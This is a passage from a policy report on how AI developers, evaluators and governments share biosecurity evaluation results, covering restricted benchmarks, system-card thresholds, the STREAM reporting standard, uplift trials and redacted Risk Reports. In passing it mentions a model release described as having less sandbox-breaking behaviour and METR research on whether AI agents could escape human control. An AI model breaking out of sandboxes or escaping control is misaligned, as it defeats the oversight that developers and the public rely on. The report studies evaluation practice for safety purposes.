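The paper also withholds part of one of its most important findings. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues call "CA-1" and do not identify, for safety reasons. That seems right while models still answer these prompts, though the public must rely on SecureBio to tell the developers and on the developers to act.

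Outsiders also need access to the prompts so they can check whether a published score still holds, because scores go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rates for two others had fallen by 12 and 15 percentage points.

Other groups restrict more. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle research tasks with hidden hazards, publishes only two of its 107 evaluations, as examples.

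### Where restricted access goes wrong

Neither IBBIS nor SecureBio appears to have published how many people have applied, how many it refused or how long decisions took, so outsiders cannot tell how well their vetting works. If hardly anyone has applied to IBBIS, the *Science* paper's restricted data has had little outside scrutiny, however good the procedure is. That would not be surprising, because checking someone else's results under a non-disclosure agreement takes time and may not lead to a publication. Alexanian said she hoped a number of people would get access, and that those who failed to get it would tell IBBIS why.

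Publishing access numbers would reveal nothing hazardous. Vivli's platform shares clinical trial data, which is also sensitive, and its *2025 Progress Report* (2025) records more than 800 approved proposals, up 33% on the year before.

Vivli's experience is less encouraging about speed, as its guidance for applicants says that a request takes an average of 5.4 months from submission to data access. Biology platforms can be quicker. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use its AI tools with restricted keywords or sequences, says that approval may take up to 30 days. Even a month is a long time for a test like BioTIER, and after five months a reader might be checking claims about models that developers have already replaced. Delays could do much more harm in an outbreak, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this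 possibility about proposed controls on pathogen data.

A more serious weakness is that the people whose work needs checking often choose the checkers. The corresponding author of the 2023 hackathon paper decided who could see more chat logs, and SecureBio vets the people who want to examine its own tests. AI firms also have an interest in the results, and several helped pay for BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in the design or analysis and did not review the manuscript before submission, which is reassuring. But they don't name the firms, so readers can't tell whether any of them make the models that scored well.

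IBBIS does better, because it gives reasons for refusals and has a committee. But applicants who think a refusal was unfair have to take it up with the organisation that refused them, and Microsoft's account mentions no independent appeal. An appeal to someone with no connection to the paper would be easy to add.

The emphasis on institutions is likely to exclude some legitimate scientists, especially in poorer countries. A committee can check a famous university in minutes, but it may never have heard of a small laboratory in a low-income country. IBBIS is willing to hear an explanation, which helps if its reviewers follow it up. SecureBio's requirement for a track record in AI safety is harder for such scientists to meet, because most organisations with one are in a few rich countries. There are no public figures on where applicants come from, so the number of people either rule has excluded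 or put off is unknown.

Looser vetting would make leaks more likely. Supporters of vetting argue, reasonably, that judging people works better than judging content. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that keyword filters suit biology poorly and are easy to get around. Some AI companies already vet scientists for access to models, and NTI's *Risky Business* mentions programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials, that impostors may get through and that intent is much harder to verify than identity.

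Access to data is harder to control than access to AI models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) points out that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close an account. Once a reader has downloaded a file, the organisation that supplied it can rely only on the agreement the reader signed.

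Under the policy in *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, applicants for the restricted data should state their purpose and how they will handle it. Approved readers should agree not to pass the material on, reproduce sensitive parts of it in public or use it to make a model more capable. They may also receive only the minimum they need. This is probably the most useful of these protections because it works even if the reader is dishonest.

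Test questions can also leak without anyone breaching an agreement. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an approved reader has to send the questions to that developer, which may be able to store them. A reserve of unused questions helps to detect this, but each time SecureBio tests such a model on its reserve, the developer could see those questions too.

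## Writing the public account in a system card

Few people will apply for restricted data, so most of what biologists, journalists and rival companies learn about a new model's biological abilities comes from its system card. The developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much to publish.

A complete biology section describes the threat model, the tests, the model's scores, the scores of people who took the same tests, the threshold at which the developer would treat the model as dangerous, and the verdict. The model's scores mean little without the rest. A score of 40% would be strong on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts scored about 20%, but poor on an exam where most students get 80%.

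Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has about 13 pages on chemical and biological tests. Expert red-teaming and a trial on virology protocols take up roughly two pages each, and automated tests about four. A second trial, on "catastrophic biology" scenarios, takes up a single page, which is enough to report the result of an experiment with human participants but hardly enough to describe the method.

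Anthropic now divides its public account between system cards, which each cover one new model, and Risk Reports, which cover its whole range of models. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, this is the arrangement under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. The new version relies less on scores that automatically rule a danger in or out, and more on overall judgement. This is sensible for a model that already gets top marks on many of the tests, but it makes verdicts harder to check, because readers can't repeat a judgement, whereas they can compare a score with a threshold.

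Companies also revise cards after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and two days later added a credit for the Center for AI Safety's part in the virology test. OpenAI (2026) added notes and an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra card in the weeks after launch. Both companies list their changes near the front, so anyone who quotes a card can say which version they used.

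### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, a model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background.

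Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, in version 3.3 of the policy. The earlier wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the later wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This looks like a higher bar, though Anthropic calls it a clarification, because a model could speed up a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best of them.

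In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The earlier wording would have made this harder to reconcile with the CB-2 judgment.

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because a developer could otherwise compare each new model with an internet that already includes the previous one, and find only a small difference every time. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry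 out the whole process of making a threat through connected equipment, with no human involved.

OpenAI's High threshold is close to CB-1, but its Critical threshold differs more from CB-2. A model that gave an expert decisive help with a new threat could reach Critical and still fall short of CB-2, because it could not do the expert's job. So when the two companies report that their models are below the top threshold, they are making different claims.

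A developer can also apply a level as a precaution. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. By November 2026, OpenAI was rating both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether testers found the ability or OpenAI couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's phrase "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" is ambiguous in the same way. Precaution is good for safety because the safeguards are applied before anyone has proof, but it makes the label weak evidence about what the model can do.

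### How much detail each company gives

Anthropic (2026) publishes plain-language summaries of its system cards on its Transparency Hub. The October 2026 summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, gives the CB-1 and CB-2 verdicts in full and explains which safeguards follow from them, but it gives the test results only as rankings. On four automated tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than one earlier Claude model and lower than another. Anthropic probably left out the scores for brevity, since it doesn't describe anything in the biology paragraphs as withheld and refers readers to the card for the complete published results.

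The summary acknowledges that Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, without human experts or participants, because it is not among the most capable models. Anthropic concludes that Haiku 5.5 does not meet the CB-2 threshold because several stronger Claude models do not meet it. Its conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5.5 relies on Claude Opus 5.5 in the same way.

This saves a lot of expensive testing, but if Anthropic has misjudged the strongest models, it has probably misjudged the others too. The ranking also has exceptions. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model overall, on part of one test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this result, which complicates its own argument.

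OpenAI's cards give some scores next to those of human experts. Its 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reports that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about correcting laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. These comparisons depend on which version of the test OpenAI used. McCaslin and colleagues point out that for the earlier o3 model, OpenAI changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but it means the o3 score isn't comparable with published scores on the original test.

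Google publishes a separate safety report with its main models. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it concluded that the model had not reached Google's threshold for helping attackers with low to medium resources. It found the model's information accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not complete or detailed enough to help such attackers significantly. This explanation is more informative than the conclusion alone, but "occasionally" could mean 2% of answers or 20%, which matters for judging how close the model came to the threshold.

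Some omissions are not the developers' choice. A card can include a score on one of SecureBio's restricted tests, for example, but not the questions. Anthropic also redacts some material by choice, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

Other companies have published much less. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven companies in 2025, it listed a biological uplift trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published a study in 2024, but it tested an older model. In its card for Llama 4, Meta mentions uplift testing but gives no results. By early 2026, DeepSeek had published nothing about testing for biological threats. Meta and xAI have at least cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks.

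The public has the least information about some of the models that are hardest to control, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download these models, and the 2023 hackathon showed how cheaply a user can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a common standard for these accounts, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They compare it to the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Developers write their cards quickly to meet commercial deadlines, so the standard includes a three-page template. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. Its criteria fall into six groups.

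*Threat relevance* is how a test relates to a danger. A card should name the ability tested and the threat model, include an example question with the model's response, and state which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. If the developer doesn't set these criteria before testing, it can change them after seeing the score.

*Test construction* covers the number and type of questions, the scoring method and the quality checks. One more correct answer raises the score by 5 percentage points on a test with 20 questions, but by only half a point on a test with 200. If people graded the answers, the card should describe the graders and report how often they agreed. If another AI model did the grading, the card should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.

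*Elicitation* includes the exact version of the model, the techniques that testers used and the safeguards that were active. Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the account should list the safeguards. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which biomedical research organisations can apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biology test of Fable would therefore mostly measure its filters and the abilities of Opus 5.

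*Model performance* covers representative scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions. Reporting only the best of ten runs would make a model look stronger than it usually is, and reporting a single run could miss an ability that the model shows only some of the time.

*Baseline performance* is the human performance the model is compared with. Readers need to know who the people were, how the developer recruited them and whether they took the same test as the model. In the computer study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, for example, the experts had far less time than the novices. If there is no human baseline, the card should explain why and offer another comparison.

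*Results interpretation* covers how a developer draws conclusions from its scores. The developer should say what would prove its conclusion wrong, how it expects the next models to perform, and whether anyone involved disagreed about what the results meant. It should also state how long its staff had to study the results before release, because a worrying score is much less likely to delay a launch if staff first see it the evening before.

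STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test, though readers could then see that the test was bad.

### Attestation

Some of these criteria conflict with safety. An example question may contain hazardous detail, and the Frontier Model Forum wants to keep elicitation techniques within trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer omit such details from the public card, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the card. They flag the criteria most likely to need this arrangement, but let developers use it wherever they reasonably believe publication would be against the public interest.

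An attestation is more useful when it specifies what the reviewer checked and found. For example, a reviewer might write, "We read all 40 withheld questions. They test the skill described in the card, and we found two with wrong answers." Readers would learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the company's biology evaluations." The reviewer also may not be free to criticise if the developer can drop the statement from the card.

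An attestation is different from a credit for testing. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Readers can conclude from this that outsiders had access to the model, but not whether any of the three saw the evidence for the biology verdict or agreed with it.

Developers can't justify most omissions from a system card by citing information hazards. The number of questions, the number of runs, the margin of error and the time allowed for interpretation seem unlikely to help an attacker, and a developer could publish them all without showing anything to a third party.

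### One biology benchmark, criterion by criterion

The table applies STREAM to the RNA test in Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for full system cards, so a summary is bound to do worse than the card it condenses. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes an RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, as the newest automated CB-2 test its authors know of.

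| STREAM criterion | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | |
| Ability and threat model | Yes: developing new biological weapons |
| Results that would rule the ability in or out | No |
| Example question and response | No |
| **Test construction** | |
| Number of questions | No |
| Question type and scoring method | Partly: predicting RNA properties and designing sequences, but no scoring method |
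| How the developer made and checked the grading criteria | No |
| Model used for grading | No |
| Automated grading process | No |
| Comparison with other graders | No |
| **Elicitation** | |
| Exact model version | Partly: the product name |
| Safeguards active during the test | No |
| Elicitation techniques | No |
| **Model performance** | |
| Representative scores | No: only "better" than two other models on one part |
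| Uncertainty and number of runs | No |
| Results under other conditions | No |
| **Baseline performance** | |
| Reason for having no human baseline | No |
| Another comparison | Yes: other Claude models |
| **Results interpretation** | |
| Conclusion linked to the evidence | Yes |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong | No |
| Predictions about future performance | No |
| Time allowed for interpretation | No |
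| Disagreements | No |

The summary meets three of the 22 criteria and partly meets two more. If a formula scores the test, the three criteria about automated graders may not apply, which leaves 19. The summary is strongest on how the threat, test and verdict are linked, which general readers most need, but it leaves out nearly everything a specialist would use to dispute the verdict.

Some of the missing items could be hazardous to publish, mainly the example question and the elicitation techniques. One more sentence could safely have included the number of questions, the score and the margin of error.

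### The acquisition-planning trial of May 2025

STREAM's statement that outsiders need to be able to scrutinise a method was written with a particular experiment in mind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported a trial that measured whether the model helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon.

Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's account of the card. Anthropic recruited them through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor and gave them up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps of acquisition.

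The control group's plans scored 25% on average. People using Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable of two new models, averaged 42%, and those using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported the uplift from Opus 4 as a ratio of 2.53. After this trial and about ten other tests, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help to people with basic training, and it released the model under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards.

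The design included an internet-only group, which the 2023 academic studies lacked. Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards, so refusals could not hide its capabilities, as they may have done in RAND's exercise. An outside firm graded the plans, which gave the scores some independence.

Reporting the ratio to two decimal places greatly overstates its precision. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 75% instead of 25% would raise the average by 5 points. That change in the control group would have lowered the ratio from about 2.5 to 2.1, while a 5-point drop would have raised it to about 3.2. Publishing every participant's score would show whether a few unusual people produced the difference, and it would not help an attacker.

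Anthropic also withheld the plans and the rubric, for a good safety reason. But without them, outside readers couldn't judge whether a plan that scored 63% was close to workable or had a fatal mistake. If a rubric gives a point for each step, a plan that gets most steps right can score well even if it would certainly fail. McCaslin and colleagues cite the trial as an example of a valuable test that is worth less if third parties can't examine the method. The trial was a good candidate for an attestation, since a biologist at a government institute could have read the 20 or 30 plans in a few days and said whether the higher-scoring ones were more dangerous.

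### Trials in the 2026 cards

As its models improved, Anthropic tested them with more highly trained people. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card, from late 2025, reports that PhD-level experts using the model were 1.97 times as successful at a virus reconstruction task as those with only internet access. The Mythos Preview card, from April 2026, reports that biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7. None of the plans they produced was fully viable.

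The ratios can fall without the models becoming less helpful, because experts do better than beginners without any help, which leaves less room for a large ratio. If a control group scores 0.37, no model can produce a ratio above 2.7. The participants and tasks also changed, so readers can't put the results on one graph. A card that gives only the ratio is therefore of little use for following the trend, and the scores of both groups are more useful.

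The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 reports a different exercise, in which teams had 16 hours to write a report on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results. No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said the task would have been impossible in the time without Mythos 5.2.

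The subjects sound harmless enough for Anthropic to name, and it describes how the model performed as well as giving scores. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and cited work that was only superficially relevant. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model. These details help readers see what kept the feasibility scores low and which problems a later model or a better product might remove.

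But these figures are only estimates of uplift. The graders arrived at 15 days by guessing what would have happened without the model, and the participants were guessing too. People can be badly wrong about this. One team in RAND's exercise thought it had the information it needed but came last among the main teams. A control group is expensive when every participant is a specialist, which may be why developers look for substitutes, but even one or two teams without the model would give readers some idea of how good the guesses are.

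The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed at 3 or below. If feasibility keeps a model under CB-2, the card should state the feasibility score that would put it over. Thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks for that score, and disclosing it is also the second criterion on STREAM's list.

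## Giving governments and outside reviewers the fuller report

Companies share some of the evidence behind a system card with governments and outside reviewers but not with the public. Government institutes test versions of models that customers never see, and a few private reviewers read company reports with most of the redactions removed. Companies set up most of these arrangements voluntarily, but the EU and three American states have since begun to make rules about what a developer must hand over and what it may withhold.

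### What the government institutes receive

The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic lists both, along with METR, among the outside organisations that have tested its models. In August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In the announcement, the institute said it would suggest safety improvements to the companies but did not say who could publish the results.

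For a biology test, the most valuable thing a company can provide is a version of the model without safeguards, because tests of the protected version reveal little about how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or got around its filters. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes several configurations of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents about its safeguards and their known weaknesses. OpenAI described giving AISI similar access to test the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

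An institute with an unprotected model can run its own tests, so it does not have to trust the developer's scores. Repeating a trial with human participants is harder. To check one, the institute's staff would need the participants' plans and the graders' notes, but the two companies' accounts cover models and safeguards in much more detail than such material.

Threat models are even more sensitive. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific routes to a new weapon, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share both with policymakers. This plan applies to CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic says its models have not crossed. Officials might want the information sooner, since detection systems take years to build.

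Few officials will see the raw evidence. According to an AISI job advertisement, its biology team writes reports and briefings for senior decision-makers in government and "other trusted partners". Ministers therefore depend on the institute's summary much as the public depends on the company's, although the institute has less reason to make the model look good.

A government also needs to decide for itself what to look for. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University advises CAISI to decide which biological outcomes matter most, work out which AI abilities could contribute to them, and then design tests for those abilities. A tester who starts from the company's threat model will tend to find only the dangers the company has already considered.

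### An evaluator's published terms

An outside reviewer's terms of access can determine what the public learns, and SecureBio has published the terms it uses. It asks developers for models without filters or safety training, and states in each public report which versions it received. If its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of testing, but never on terms that depend on the result.

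Developers read SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a finding just for being unfavourable. SecureBio withholds hazardous details, using as one guide the prompts in its BioTIER test that models should refuse. It states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It publishes separately from the developer so that a company can't quote only the reassuring part of a finding.

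These terms solve the problem of a company dropping a critical statement from its system card. But SecureBio promises public reports only where it considers them appropriate and helpful, so the absence of a report is hard to interpret. The developer also decides whether to invite SecureBio back for the next model. An evaluator with several clients and its own grants can afford to lose one client, but it would still lose the access it needs to do its work.

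### Who reads Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has the most detailed public rules for showing outsiders a fuller document. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The report covers their abilities, the threats they might pose, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Different readers get different versions:

| Reader | Version |
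|---|---|
| Public | Redacted, with the existence of each redaction disclosed |
| Staff with regular clearance | Minimally redacted |
| At least 200 employees | Unredacted |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and internal feedback on it |
| Outside reviewers, if there are any | Redacted only to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights |

The Trust is a body of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors. The policy's review and governance rules do not list any government agency as a reader, so officials who want the full text have to rely on another agreement or law.

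Anthropic's reasons for redacting the public version include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company aims to justify each redaction briefly but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". The table of contents of the February 2026 report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers can therefore tell that something is missing, which they can't do with most system cards.

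Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on whether they accept its stated reasons for redaction, whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which they disagree with the company. A biologist could therefore write that a redacted passage was a trade secret with no bearing on safety, or that it was the weakest part of the argument, without revealing what it contained. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise criticise both the report and how Anthropic treated them.

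The policy also has sensible rules about who can review. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience in testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic may give different sections to different specialists, but the policy does not require a biologist to review the biology sections.

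The most serious weakness is the rule for when a review must happen. Anthropic guarantees one only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. That definition does not consider biological capabilities. If a future model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but not Anthropic's own researchers, the policy would not guarantee an outside review, even if the company redacted nearly all the biological evidence. Yet biology is where redactions are most likely to be necessary. The Trust could still request a review, but that review could be private.

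Even a guaranteed review may come too late to affect a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when it goes to the Board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the models may have been on sale for months. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they don't have to change anything in response to a critical review. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and says it will try to finish reviews earlier.

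### What the reviewers found

METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The review is a good test of what a reader with extra access can contribute, although the section was not about biology. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR also used confidential information from an earlier review.

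METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but not with its argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

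A one-line attestation that METR "agreed with Anthropic's assessment" would have been accurate but badly misleading. The review also prompted changes, and METR prepared a second version to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. That version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is strong evidence that a reviewer who depends on a company for access can criticise it in public, but it is only one case, and METR agreed with Anthropic on the point that mattered most commercially.

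The next Risk Report, in August 2026, disclosed a more troubling failure involving biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from sending their conversations for review.

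Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open. A reviewer with an unredacted copy would not have learned of the gap, because the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. Reading the full report protects outsiders against selective publication, but to find what the company has overlooked, they need to be able to ask questions and inspect systems themselves.

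Governments and outside reviewers might ask about, for example, Anthropic's search for misuse. The company used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-team exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

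Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That may well be right. But the company wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, so checking only a sample of the red-team transcripts was a poor choice. By a rough calculation, finding nothing concerning in a random 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible with up to about 35 concerning ones in the full set. An outside biologist could have read the other 348 in a week or two.

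The Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, TheZvi (2026) thought the Trust should request one next time at the latest. He was impressed by how much Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily and found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Someone with the unredacted text could partly check whether that is true.

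Anthropic did commission one unusual review. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The 24-minute review objected to the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative about the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and concluded that an abstracted account would have been possible. Anthropic published the criticism, so readers know that the missing incident is important. The Next Web reports that the review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest, and a company's own product can't replace an independent reader.

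Outside review of evidence on biological risks has lagged behind review of other risks. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders an early version to test for risks such as autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's verdict on those risks relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, and evidence of that kind most needs outside review.

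### The equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's fuller documents are mainly for internal readers. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees that makes recommendations to the company's leaders. OpenAI can bring in outside evaluators or ask experts for an opinion, but it does not commit in the framework to showing the complete reports to anyone outside the company.

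OpenAI has sometimes gone further. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Outside experts reviewed the method, and the model card listed which of their recommendations OpenAI had adopted and which it had not. This gave the public an unusually clear record of what the reviewers had wanted.

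Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to tell governments about any "unmitigated and material risk", and may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. If Google decides that its safeguards are adequate, the risk no longer counts as unmitigated, so Google has no reason under this clause to tell anyone about the ability they are guarding against. In practice Google shares more, and it gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

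All of these companies have shown that they can share more with outsiders when they choose. Between March and June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR was studying whether AI agents could escape human control, but its method is not specific to that risk, and a biosecurity organisation could use it to review four companies' uplift trials.

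### What the law lets developers withhold

The EU gives officials the strongest claim to the full text. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that has signed the Code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases such a model. In the report, the company explains how it assessed the risks, what its tests found and how it responded.

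A signatory may redact the Model Report it sends to the AI Office only where a national security law requires it, so commercial secrecy is not a valid reason. The exception could still matter for biology, because an American company might conclude that US law prevents it from sending a detailed threat model abroad. The AI Office would then not receive the part of the report it most needed.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but only at a high level. Signatories may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

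California's SB 53 starts instead from what the developer publishes. Developers can redact those documents for commercial as well as safety reasons. They must keep the unredacted originals, but nobody has to read them, so the originals will mainly be useful to an investigator who already suspects something.

Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths, but excludes information available in substantially similar form from sources other than an AI model. That exclusion resembles an uplift test, but it has no control group, so the developer has to judge for itself how similar the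 other sources are.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it to be closer to California's law, with similar grounds for redaction. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger. A worrying result from a planned biology test would probably not count as an incident under either law.

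Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. California's rule on retained originals doesn't assign an outsider to look at them, and an auditor could do that. For biology, this depends on whether the auditor can read the redacted passages and employs someone who understands them. An auditor who only compares a company's published policy with its published report may confirm that the two are consistent without learning whether the model is dangerous.

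If a trial found that an AI model raised novices' success at a sensitive task from 10% to 50%, a signatory to the European Code should include the result in its Model Report, where the AI Office would see the figures and the method. In California, the developer could publish a summary stating that the model gives significant help, redact the task and keep the original. Californian officials might never see the number, and European officials who saw it would have to keep it confidential.

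None of this obliges a government to act on the result. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, require them to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model, but it can choose not to. AISI and CAISI can warn a company but have no power of their own to stop a release. If an official reads an alarming report and decides that the safeguards are good enough, the public may never learn about the decision. US federal officials also get less information than they once did, because President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report such tests.

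Confidentiality has a practical advantage, because a company that expects every finding to become public will be reluctant to write down its worst doubts. Officials could keep that advantage and still publish how many biology reports they received, how many prompted questions and how many led to a change before release.

### Evaluators inside the company

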